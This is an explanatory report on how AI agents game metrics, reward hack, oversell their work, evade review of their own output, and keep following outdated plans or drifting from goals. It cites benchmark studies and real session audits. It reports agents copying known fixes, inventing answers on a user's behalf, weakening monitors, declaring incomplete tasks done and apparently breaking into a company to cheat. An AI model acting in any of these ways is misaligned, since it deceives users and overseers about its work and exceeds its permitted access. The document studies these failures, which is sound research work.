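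In one category, which resembles ordinary office work, the agent prepares documents for a client and must pass a quality review whose logs lead to a competitor's finished version. Opus 5.5 never took the competitor's version, GPT-6 Astra took it in 55% of runs, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol took it every time. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests business pressure more directly. Its agents pursue an ordinary performance target (KPI) inside an isolated computer system. Nobody asks them to do harm, and the score reflects how often and how seriously they break a constraint while pursuing the target. The shop's owner could build a small version of this test by giving the ordering agent its stock-cost target and a rule that the shelf must never be empty.

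The same generation of models looks far better on programming. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to examine runs that had passed SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. They counted a violation only if the trace showed what the agent did, that it acted knowingly, and that the act was relevant to the grade. The share of passed tasks with a violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Fable 5, then 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the drop came from a decline in one kind of cheating, copying the official fix from the project's stored history.

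Part of that drop could be an artefact, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, and failed tasks aren't counted. But when Luo and colleagues looked only at tasks that both Fable models had passed, the rate still fell from 67% to 11%. They don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they could not rule out that the newer models had less access to the project history or the internet.

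The study by Phan and colleagues found similar rates of cheating in its software category, with 10% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra cheated in 90% of its runs on mathematical research, and in all of its runs on number puzzles that it was supposed to solve without writing code. Whatever improved its conduct in software repair has not carried over to these tasks, so a clean record on a programming benchmark is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in other work, such as ordering coffee.

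An audit can also find no gaming because the test was designed to prevent it. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose research experiments, an AI auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The paper credits this partly to prompts and tasks designed to leave little room for hacking.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

The cheapest remedy is to ask. METR tried several wordings in June 2025, and Rogero reprints the results:

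| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to methods that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help Alzheimer's researchers, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests few runs for each wording, so the differences between rows may be noise. Still, no wording came close to solving the problem.

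Later results vary widely by model. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on their conflicting puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with one of the looser prompts and 1% with the strictest. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. That prompt told the agent to stop and explain which test was wrong instead of cheating. Prasad and colleagues added a rule against invalid methods, which lowered the average hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with the rule than without it.

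By autumn 2026, some models responded strongly to being told not to cheat. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!", GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47% to 3% and Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%. Users of responsive models might as well include the sentence. But the researchers point out that an explicit ban also signals to the model that someone may be checking, so a test that includes one may make the model look better than it is in ordinary use.

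None of this would have saved the shop's coffee sales, because ordering less to lower stock cost doesn't obviously count as cheating. The owner would have had to forbid empty shelves specifically, and an owner who had thought of that could have included it in the metric.

### Real programming sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce (2026) studied 8,600 transcripts of agents working for real users. The transcripts came from its own staff's work and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. Transluce measured overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the trace supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening the review of the agent's own work without permission. Neither is identical to reward hacking, but both make a session look more successful than it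 was, and busy users often have only that appearance to judge by.

For each behaviour, Claude Fable drafted a rubric for judging transcripts, based on a description and some annotated examples. The researchers rewrote each one by hand and tested it on 100 random sessions. Under the rubric for overselling, the judge collects the agent's claims, looks for the evidence for each one in the trace, and decides whether a reasonable user would be misled. Claude Opus 5 then judged the transcripts. Whenever Opus 5 called a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best available defence of the agent before deciding whether the verdict should stand.

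A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. In one session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each question and saved them all as the user's.

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. At that rate, a team that runs 50 sessions a day would see an average of nearly one case of severe overselling a day.

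These percentages could be too high or too low. A single user contributed almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review process for an agent to weaken. The second model could reject cases that the first had wrongly rated severe, but it did not search for cases the first had missed. Transluce also found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission. It warns against using its data to compare models because people chose different models for different work. A model used mostly for difficult jobs in large projects has more chances to go wrong than one used to correct spelling.

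### Do more capable models hack more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models game their metrics more. In June 2026, Cursor, a programming software company, used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues saw the same trend, except among Claude models, where newer ones cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for stronger models. METR detected the highest rate in a new and very capable model, while Luo and colleagues found that violations rose for several generations and then fell sharply.

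Some of this difference comes from what the researchers measured. The gap between visible and hidden test scores includes honest attempts that fall short, and stronger models make fewer of those. Passing an impossible test takes some ingenuity, so a weak model may cheat less often because it can't find a way to do it.

It also helps to split the rate into parts. Suppose an agent hacks only when it gets stuck. Then

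hacking rate = chance of getting stuck × chance of finding a shortcut × chance of taking it

Suppose an older model gets stuck on 80% of tasks, finds a shortcut in a quarter of those cases and takes half of the shortcuts it finds. It then games its metric on 10% of tasks. A newer model gets stuck on only 40% of the same tasks but finds a shortcut in 90% of those cases. If it also takes half of the shortcuts it finds, it games its metric on 18% of tasks. On harder tasks, where it gets stuck 80% of the time, that rises to 36%. If its developer has trained it to take only one shortcut in ten, the rate on the original tasks is 3.6%.

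In the invented figures, greater ability can push the rate either way, and there is some evidence for each factor. Every model's rate rose on Thaman's harder tasks. Phan and colleagues reported that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did. The older models were also less likely to use a clue once they had found it, so skill alone doesn't explain the newer models' higher rates. How often a model uses the clues it finds seems to depend heavily on the developer, since Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are both recent but are at opposite ends of the range on the same test. There is probably no single answer to whether capability increases hacking.

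### How training strengthens the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple version keeps only the runs that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Suppose a model tries a hack in 1% of its runs and the hack always passes, while honest attempts at the same hard task pass only 2% of the time. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 pass by hacking and 198 pass honestly, so a third of the new training examples are hacks. A model that imitates them exactly will hack in a third of its runs. If its honest pass rate stays at 2%, another round raises the share of runs with hacks to 96%.

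On an easy task, where honest attempts pass 80% of the time, hacks would make up only about 1% of passing runs, and training would hardly increase hacking. Real training is less crude than this calculation, and it usually improves honest attempts too. But the arithmetic shows why it is dangerous to train agents on hard tasks with a grader they can fool.

Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on worked examples, exploited shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, but this isn't proven, because all of the training after the shared base model differed.

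Rogero summarises two other studies that followed models during training. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared training with and without a blocker that cut off one route to existing solutions. Rogero reads the comparison as some evidence that successful hacks reinforce themselves. With the blocker in place, the agents looked for other routes. Højmark and colleagues, in a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, gave o3 different beliefs about what its users, its developer and its grader wanted. When these wishes conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and more so as training went on. This experiment comes closer to showing a motive than a count of hacks can, because the researchers varied what the model believed about the grader and observed what changed.

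Developers can penalise known hacks during training, but this reduced hacking without ending it in later work by the Qwen team. Anthropic has also tried inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, and it seems to learn less general dishonesty from hacking. Nobody understands well why this works, and Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

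### From a test rate to an everyday deployment

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things:

| Study | What counts | Share of what | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | A logged act that fits one of six kinds of exploit | Scored tasks and chains of tasks | 0% to 13.9% |
| Prasad and colleagues | A final solution that relies on a shortcut | Runs | 20.8% to 76.1% |
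| Phan and colleagues | An attempt to cheat, even a failed one | Mostly runs, averaged over ten categories | 11% to 78% |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Knowing exploitation that bears on the grade | Tasks that the model passed | 0% to 73% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling or severe monitor evasion | Real sessions | 1.8% and 1.9% |

Counting violations by task instead of by attempt can double the reported rate. Luo and colleagues count a task as violated if any of the passing attempts at it broke the rules. If an agent cheats in 30% of its attempts and makes three independent attempts at each task, 66% of tasks will contain a violation.

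Small changes to the set-up matter as much. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, in which the agent could secretly consult a chess program. The original instructions asked the agent to beat the best chess programs in the world, which no language model can do unaided. When the researchers changed that one sentence to ask about its ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15% and Fable 5.1's from 30% to 0%. Separately, they replaced the software around Muse Spark 1.3 with a general-purpose alternative, and its average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%.

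For these reasons, the tests are better for comparisons than for forecasts. If the same agents do the same tasks with and without access to an answer file, the difference in how often they hack is informative even when neither rate would hold elsewhere. To forecast how often an agent will hack at work, an owner would also need to know how often the work offers a tempting shortcut. Most of these tests offer one every time, and nobody has measured how often one comes up in running a shop.

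A rate also doesn't show how serious each case is. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test, would each add one to a count of cheating runs, as would an agent that peeked at an answer. A rate of zero also has a margin of error. GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero comes from 96 tasks, and if those are a fair sample, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

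Most of these studies count an agent as hacking only when it does something it had reason to know its user would not want. They would never count the shop's ordering agent, even though it empties the shelf in every run.

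## Why does an agent keep following a plan after conditions change?

Sticking to a plan is often sensible, because reconsidering takes time and the world keeps changing in the meantime. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this delay in simulated fires, floods and high winds, where an agent had to carry valuable objects to safety. Many simulators pause while a language model works out its next move. With the pause, an agent built on Claude 4.6 Sonnet saved 71% of the value at stake in the fires. When the fire kept burning during each decision, the agent saved 18%. It took almost ten seconds per decision, and across the three hazards it did worse than a simple set of fixed rules.

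Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built a theory of planning around this problem in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, treating an intention as a commitment. Someone who plans to attend a meeting stops considering whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and makes her other plans assuming she will be there. The plan saves her effort only because she doesn't keep reconsidering it.

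An agent that commits to a plan must still be able to give it up. Bratman and colleagues propose a design in which a filter rejects options that conflict with existing plans, and an override lists the conditions under which the agent considers such an option anyway. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders after every surprise and its plans no longer save effort. If it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. On this account, the shop's agent is right not to rethink its coffee orders every hour, but its override is faulty because it doesn't list a new delivery time as a reason to reconsider.

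In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) acknowledge that many problems would disappear if Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, made a new plan after every step, but they reject this because it would take too much computation. Instead, the robot stored each plan with the conditions its steps required. After every action, a program called PLANEX searched backwards from the goal for the latest point at which the rest of the plan would still work.

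Suppose the plan was to go into the next room and push a box back through the door. If the box was already in the right place, PLANEX stopped. If the robot was beside the box, it pushed, and if the push failed, it could push again. PLANEX requested a new plan only when no part of the old one applied. But it checked the plan's conditions against the robot's stored description of the world, so it could approve a plan based on outdated information. The shop's agent can't make even that check, because it stored the number 40 without any conditions.

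### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how commitment to a plan affects an agent's effectiveness in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and vanish. An agent scores points by reaching holes before they vanish, and its effectiveness is the share of available points it earns. A bold agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity.

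The researchers varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better if planning took little time, since bold agents kept heading for holes that had vanished. Cautious agents lost this advantage when planning took a long time.

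Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, extended the experiment to a richer Tileworld, in which agents also had to refuel and build stockpiles. The study combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed at every rate, though the difference was not significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its lead first grew and then shrank as the world changed faster. Pollack's explanation is that saving time matters little in a slow world because the agent has enough time for everything. In a very fast world, the agent fails at most tasks anyway, so each missed opportunity matters more.

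Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack never found an environment in which agents did better by being more willing to reconsider their plans. Pollack's Tileworld was richer and gave agents more to think about, so reconsidering may have taken longer. In either case, the best degree of commitment depends on the environment, which an agent's designer may not know in advance.

In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide before each step whether to reconsider its plan. It reconsiders only if it estimates that the benefit would outweigh the time lost. This agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. However, it had to know the pattern of changes beforehand, and the pattern had to stay the same. The researchers concede that this is a demanding assumption, and a shop, for example, rarely knows how often its suppliers will move.

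### How often to check

A rough estimate of the rate of change is enough for a simple rule. Suppose an agent checks its assumptions every T days and each check costs k dollars, so that checking costs k/T a day. Changes arrive at an average rate of r per day, and each day on an outdated plan loses c dollars. A change is equally likely to come at any time between two checks, so the plan is outdated for an average of T/2 days before the next check. Altogether,

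cost per day ≈ k/T + rcT/2

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −k/T² + rc/2, equals zero, which gives

best interval: T = √(2k/(rc))

Suppose the shop's agent now orders everything the shop sells. Confirming the suppliers' terms costs $20 in staff time, something important changes every ten days on average, and an outdated plan loses the shop $100 a day. With k = 20, r = 0.1 and c = 100, the best interval is √(40/10), or two days. Checking that often costs $20 a day, half for checks and half for losses. Checking every day or every four days costs $25 a day. An owner who misjudges the rate of change by a factor of four would choose one of those intervals and pay a quarter more than necessary.

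The formula assumes that changes are rare within an interval. For weekly checks, it predicts a cost of about $38 a day, but the true cost is closer to $31 because a second change in the same week doesn't make an already outdated plan more outdated.

It also assumes that every check finds and fixes the problem. If each check misses half the changes, a change goes unnoticed for three times as long on average, and the best interval falls to about 28 hours. Some harm continues even after a successful check. Once the coffee supplier has moved, even a correct order takes ten days to arrive. This adds to the harm from each change but doesn't affect the best interval, because checking more often can't shorten the delay.

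If the agent can read the suppliers' websites itself for five cents, the best interval between checks drops to 2.4 hours. At that price, the cost of checking doesn't justify leaving a plan outdated for weeks. Agents built on language models also have their own weaknesses that make them keep using old facts.

### Why language models keep using old facts

A language model works from its context, the text it receives each time it produces output. An agent's context includes its instructions and the results its tools have returned so far. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that reads an online shop's settings file, which grants free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent replies that the order doesn't qualify for free shipping, because the old version of the file is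 still in its context and nothing marks it as outdated.

The researchers tested this with 40 questions that an agent had to answer from a set of documents. They falsified a fact, let the agent read it, then immediately restored the correct version. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when nobody tampered with the documents, so the old text caused the errors. An alert naming the modified file raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. Because the researchers changed a fact in every task, and at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

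A model may use an old fact even when the new one is also in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave models logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state, such as which parcel was in a certain slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures hit a length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state instead of the history. Few jobs require an agent to follow so many dependent moves. Four reasoning models each chose the best action for at least 88 of 96 prompts in simpler purchasing and scheduling problems with revised constraints.

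Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in smaller models whose inner workings they could inspect. When one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, answered with an old value, a simple classifier could usually still read the current value from the model's internal state. The researchers traced the model's failure to use the current value to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the context influences the next word.

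Several old values can together outweigh the current one. If the current value receives three times as much attention as each of nine old values, it still gets only a quarter of the total. Redirecting attention towards the current value corrected most of these errors, which is good evidence that attention to old values causes them in small models. Frontier models may fail for other reasons.

Repeating an old value can make a model more likely to use it. Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7% when a mention of an old preference appeared closer to the question, even though the mention explicitly described the preference as a past one. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers in either case. An agent's own earlier steps might have a similar effect, since every past coffee order in the trace is another example of ordering at 40 packs. That is conjecture, but it fits the goal drift experiments,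 in which models continued the pattern of decisions they inherited.

Long-running agents also keep notes outside the context and retrieve them when needed. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested 400 cases in which new information invalidates an old memory without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Even the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 55.2% overall. Its results depended heavily on how the question was put:

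| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asked whether the old fact still holds | Given a request that takes the old fact for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The new information concerns the same fact | 92% | 30% |
| The new information concerns a related fact | 69% | 14% |

An email from the shop's supplier about a new warehouse could easily cause the hardest kind of error. The email may not mention delivery times, so the agent has to work out that its old figure may be out of date. If its next task is to decide how much coffee to order on a three-day delivery, the outdated figure is built into the task.

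Retrieval can add to the problem, because many memory systems look for notes that resemble the question. A question about cycling resembles the old note about cycling more than the new one about a leg. In LightMem, the most successful of the existing memory systems in the study, for questions about whether an old fact still held, the old evidence came first in 88.2% of searches. Earlier, when the new information arrived, LightMem had often retrieved the conflicting old note, but it marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update.

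Two other causes follow from how these systems work, though it is conjecture how many stale plans they produce. A model's training data ends on a certain date, so an agent that doesn't look up a tax rate may use last year's rate. Unless the software adds timestamps, a tool result from three weeks ago also looks the same in the context as one from three minutes ago.

Models may also have picked up escalation of commitment, the human tendency to persist with a failing course of action despite warning signs. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations for it, including money already spent and a feeling of responsibility for the original choice. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues found that language models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions such sunk costs, even if stopping has the higher expected value. Advice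 about a project is only indirect evidence of how an agent treats its own plan, and the shop's agent has no sunk costs in the number 40.

### Deciding when to replan

One remedy is to keep the agent's context current. Liu and colleagues built a program called Concord, which links each tool result to its source and detects when the source changes. It updates the text in place after a small change, and after a larger one it removes the text and tells the agent to reread the source. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly and processed less text than they had without help. But the test used only local files, where software can detect every edit. It can't detect a supplier's move in the same way, so the agent has to check for it.

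Chao and colleagues tried a similar approach for memory. Their prototype, CUPMEM, looks for notes that new information may have invalidated and marks them as stale before anyone asks a question. It raised the score of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68%. But the model succeeded in fewer than half the cases where it had to apply the new fact without a hint.

Correcting the facts doesn't correct a plan that the agent has already derived from them, as in the case of the cancelled shipment that went out anyway. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute a staleness score for the plan itself. It compares the situation now with a snapshot from the time of planning:

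staleness = λ_T S_T + λ_A S_A + λ_O S_O + λ_H S_H

The four S terms measure elapsed time, the agent's movement, changes in the objects it might rescue, and changes in the fire, flood or wind. The λ values set how much each term counts. When the score reaches a threshold, δ, the agent discards the plan and makes a new one.

The object term gives more weight to valuable things:

S_O = total weight of the objects that changed / total weight of all objects

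An object counts as changed if its position, visibility or rescue status is different. Its weight is 1 + β × value, so with β = 1, a handbag worth 5 points has a weight of 6, and two hairbrushes worth 1 point each have a weight of 2 each. S_O is 6/10 if only the handbag has moved and 2/10 if only one hairbrush has.

The complete system saved 44% of the value on average, compared with 25% for the best ordinary language-model agent. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the score, because the system also prepares several steps in advance and has a second model that reviews actions while the agent carries them out. One weakness is that the formula counts changes to objects the plan doesn't involve.

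*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates teams of characters in video games and uses a small neural network to detect stale plans. The network's inputs are the characters and objects that the remaining steps refer to, their current states, and how those states have changed. It calculates the probability that the team needs a new plan, and the system replans if that probability exceeds a threshold.

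In the battle game *Honor of Kings*, the system completed 86.3% of its tasks, compared with 68.7% for its rival DPT-Agent. Most of that lead came from special training for the model that writes the plans. Without that training, the system completed 72.1%, a lead within the margin of error. Like the staleness score, the detector can respond only to things it measures, so it would not help the shop unless it measured delivery time.

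Irreversible actions deserve their own check. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that learning from failure comes too late once an agent has, for example, deleted an important file. Their agent checks each plan against a list of common planning errors before carrying it out, and replans if progress stalls or the plan stops being feasible. The list covers unverified requirements, badly chosen tools and superficial reading, but not outdated facts.

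To cover those, the shop's agent could store the assumption behind the number 40 along with its source and date (three-day delivery, supplier's website, 4 March). It would then reread the website before every order, which for coffee means every six days. That is close to the six and a half days the formula gives if the delivery time changes about once a year, a check costs $1 and the outdated rule loses $17.50 a day. After the supplier's move, the agent would discover the ten-day delivery with 40 packs left. The shelves would still be empty for six days, but the agent could keep the shortage from recurring.

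## How well do agents adapt when conditions change during a task?

The best agents of spring 2026 completed about a third of the tasks in STT-Arena, a test in which a change partway through each task makes the first plan unworkable. Hui and colleagues built its 227 tasks from collections of user requests and set each one in a small simulated world with its own tools. Every task has a trigger, a rule that changes this world when a condition is met. For example, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic, but the clinic shortens its opening hours after the van has left.

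To make sure that the triggers mattered, the researchers had one AI agent write a plan as if nothing would change and another carry it out. They kept a task only if the plan failed, so an agent that never replans should fail every task that still has a solution. In 30 of the tasks, the change leaves no solution, and an agent passes by recognising this and telling the user. For the others, software compares the final state of the simulated world with a checklist. These are some of the success rates, averaged over three runs:

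| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.2% |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29.1% | 19.9% | 14.1% | 64.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 18.3% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 35.39%, and solved 33% of the tasks that still had a solution. It failed more than half of the easy tasks, which need at most one corrective action. Repeated attempts helped, but none of the three models tested this way solved half the tasks, even when one success in eight tries was enough. All these models now have successors, which may do better.

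STT-Agent-4B is a small model that Hui and colleagues trained to adapt, starting from a relative of Qwen-3-4B. In the paper's results table, it beats several large open models but trails every closed model except the small, cheap versions, despite the abstract's claim that it outperforms frontier models. It leads Qwen-3-4B by 16.6 points, and 7.2 of those come from the impossible tasks, which make up only 13% of the test. Much of what it learned was to admit that a task could no longer succeed, which is useful but doesn't help it complete tasks that are still possible.

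Models coped fairly well when a booking window closed, a vehicle turned up at another depot or demand shifted between areas. They did badly when the order of priorities changed, a new rule closed a route or one failure caused others further along.

Hui and colleagues also gave four models a version of the tasks without triggers. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, so an agent's score when conditions stay the same poorly predicts how it will cope when they change. But not every failure in STT-Arena is a failure to replan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reports tests of small models on 104 tasks on live websites, in which carrying out the individual steps caused more problems than planning them. One round of replanning still raised the success rate substantially.

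### A delivery that fell 180 doses short

In one failed run, the agent noticed the change and responded sensibly but didn't finish the task. It had to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic before 15:00, from a northern warehouse if possible and otherwise from an eastern one.

1. The agent found 500 doses in the northern warehouse, reserved them and sent a vehicle.
2. The warehouse's cooling system failed. The simulation quarantined the doses and cancelled both the reservation and the vehicle.
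3. The agent noticed the cancellation and checked the eastern warehouse, which had 320 doses. It reserved them all.
4. It sent a second vehicle, due at 14:35. The software confirmed the dispatch, and the agent declared the task complete.

The clinic was 180 doses short. A southern warehouse had 200 doses, but the agent never looked there. Hui and colleagues classify this as a missing check after adapting, because the agent treated the success of its last action as the success of the whole task.

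Comparing failed runs with successful ones revealed two other recurring errors. One is that agents misread the cause of a failure. An agent was booking a flight through Amsterdam when a new visa rule took effect, and the booking software rejected the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent retyped the passenger and flight numbers in several ways, confirmed that seats were still available and tried again. Then it chose a connection through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

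The other is stale-state execution, or acting on an outdated picture of the world, which Hui and colleagues call a dominant error. In their example, an agent had to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It requested an irrigation schedule that it assumed existed, and when the software found none, it tried more than 20 other names instead of creating a schedule. Nothing suggests that the schedule had ever existed, so this looks more like an ordinary wrong assumption than a stale plan. An agent that ignores error messages will probably be prone to both wrong assumptions and stale plans.

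### When most plans don't break

The failure rate of about two thirds applies to tasks that researchers designed so that the plan would break. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks and 33% of those that change midway, and one task in fifty changes. Its overall success rate is 88.9%, about one percentage point lower than if no tasks changed. For short jobs like these, ordinary mistakes cause far more failures than poor adaptation.

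An agent that runs for months will sooner or later face a change in conditions. If it has a one-in-three chance of handling each change, independently of the others, its chance of handling three in a row is about 4%.

STT-Arena may also overstate how well agents adapt. Its triggers tend to leave a visible sign, such as an error message or an expected result that doesn't appear, but the shop's ordering agent gets no such sign when its supplier moves. A simulated user also answers the agent's questions during the test, and models did worse without one. The shop's agent may have nobody to ask when it orders coffee overnight.

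### Holding to a goal under pressure

Arike and colleagues' study of goal drift, *Technical Report*, tested four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, as portfolio managers at a fictional investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter, the agent traded stocks while news articles and emails pushed it towards a competing goal, in this case profit. No message contained an instruction to change its goal.

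The researchers compared each run with one without pressure:

drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

Drift measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in suitable stocks falls under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drift of 0.2. When given a plain statement of the goal, agents drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only its own goal and completely ignore the other significantly reduced drift for every model.

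In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, which it had to check for itself, and then switch to minimising emissions. The researchers also measured drift through inaction here, which meant keeping stocks from the first phase that the agent should have sold. This was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the emissions goal almost perfectly even after 64 quarters of maximising profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

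This version resembles following an outdated plan. An agent may keep buying oil stocks because it hasn't checked the fund's current size, in which case telling it the size should help. If it knows the size and still keeps buying them, it has drifted.

The length of the record didn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted less. When the agents' own replies were replaced with nonsense instead, they drifted more as the record got longer. The models apparently copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, even when it made no sense. The researchers consider this only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

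### Taking over from another agent

Newer models resisted this pressure on their own, but Menon and colleagues found that their performance varied widely when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps of drift. Each model had ten steps to correct the portfolio. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 recovered in the longest test with a temporary goal.

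In that test, most of the models spent each new budget on the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Models could also keep the wrong stocks without a handover. In one run, Qwen3-235B called two of its old stocks a drag on returns and prime candidates for sale. It kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions told it to use all its funds.

Menon and colleagues also let an agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning, Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" A shop owner who corrects a bad metric could run into the same problem. Editing the instruction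 may not be enough if the agent's context still contains months of its own decisions, so it seems safer to announce the change or start a new session.

The effect of a handover depends on the task. The researchers also simulated an emergency room, where the agent was instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to prioritise the sickest. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The score measures only departure from the instructions, and most people would probably prefer the agent that drifted in this case. Each setting had only five or ten runs, and the agent always had two goals to choose between.

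A handover can pass on an outdated plan in much the same way. Suppose the shop replaces its ordering agent after the supplier's move and gives the new one the old log. The log lists fifty orders, all placed when stock fell to 40 packs, but no delivery times. If the new agent copies the pattern, it will follow an outdated plan without ever having seen the delivery time that once justified it.

A good record might have the opposite effect. In Arike and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions instead of its own, although the differences were usually not significant. Neither study tested handover notes, but a short note listing the goal and the assumptions, with dates, would at least give the next agent something to check.

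### Running a business

Trials in which agents run a business resemble the shop more closely, because deliveries, customers and prices keep changing without a researcher choosing each change to disrupt the agent's plan. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents managed a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to when the agent's context filled up, which suggests that a lack of memory did not cause them.

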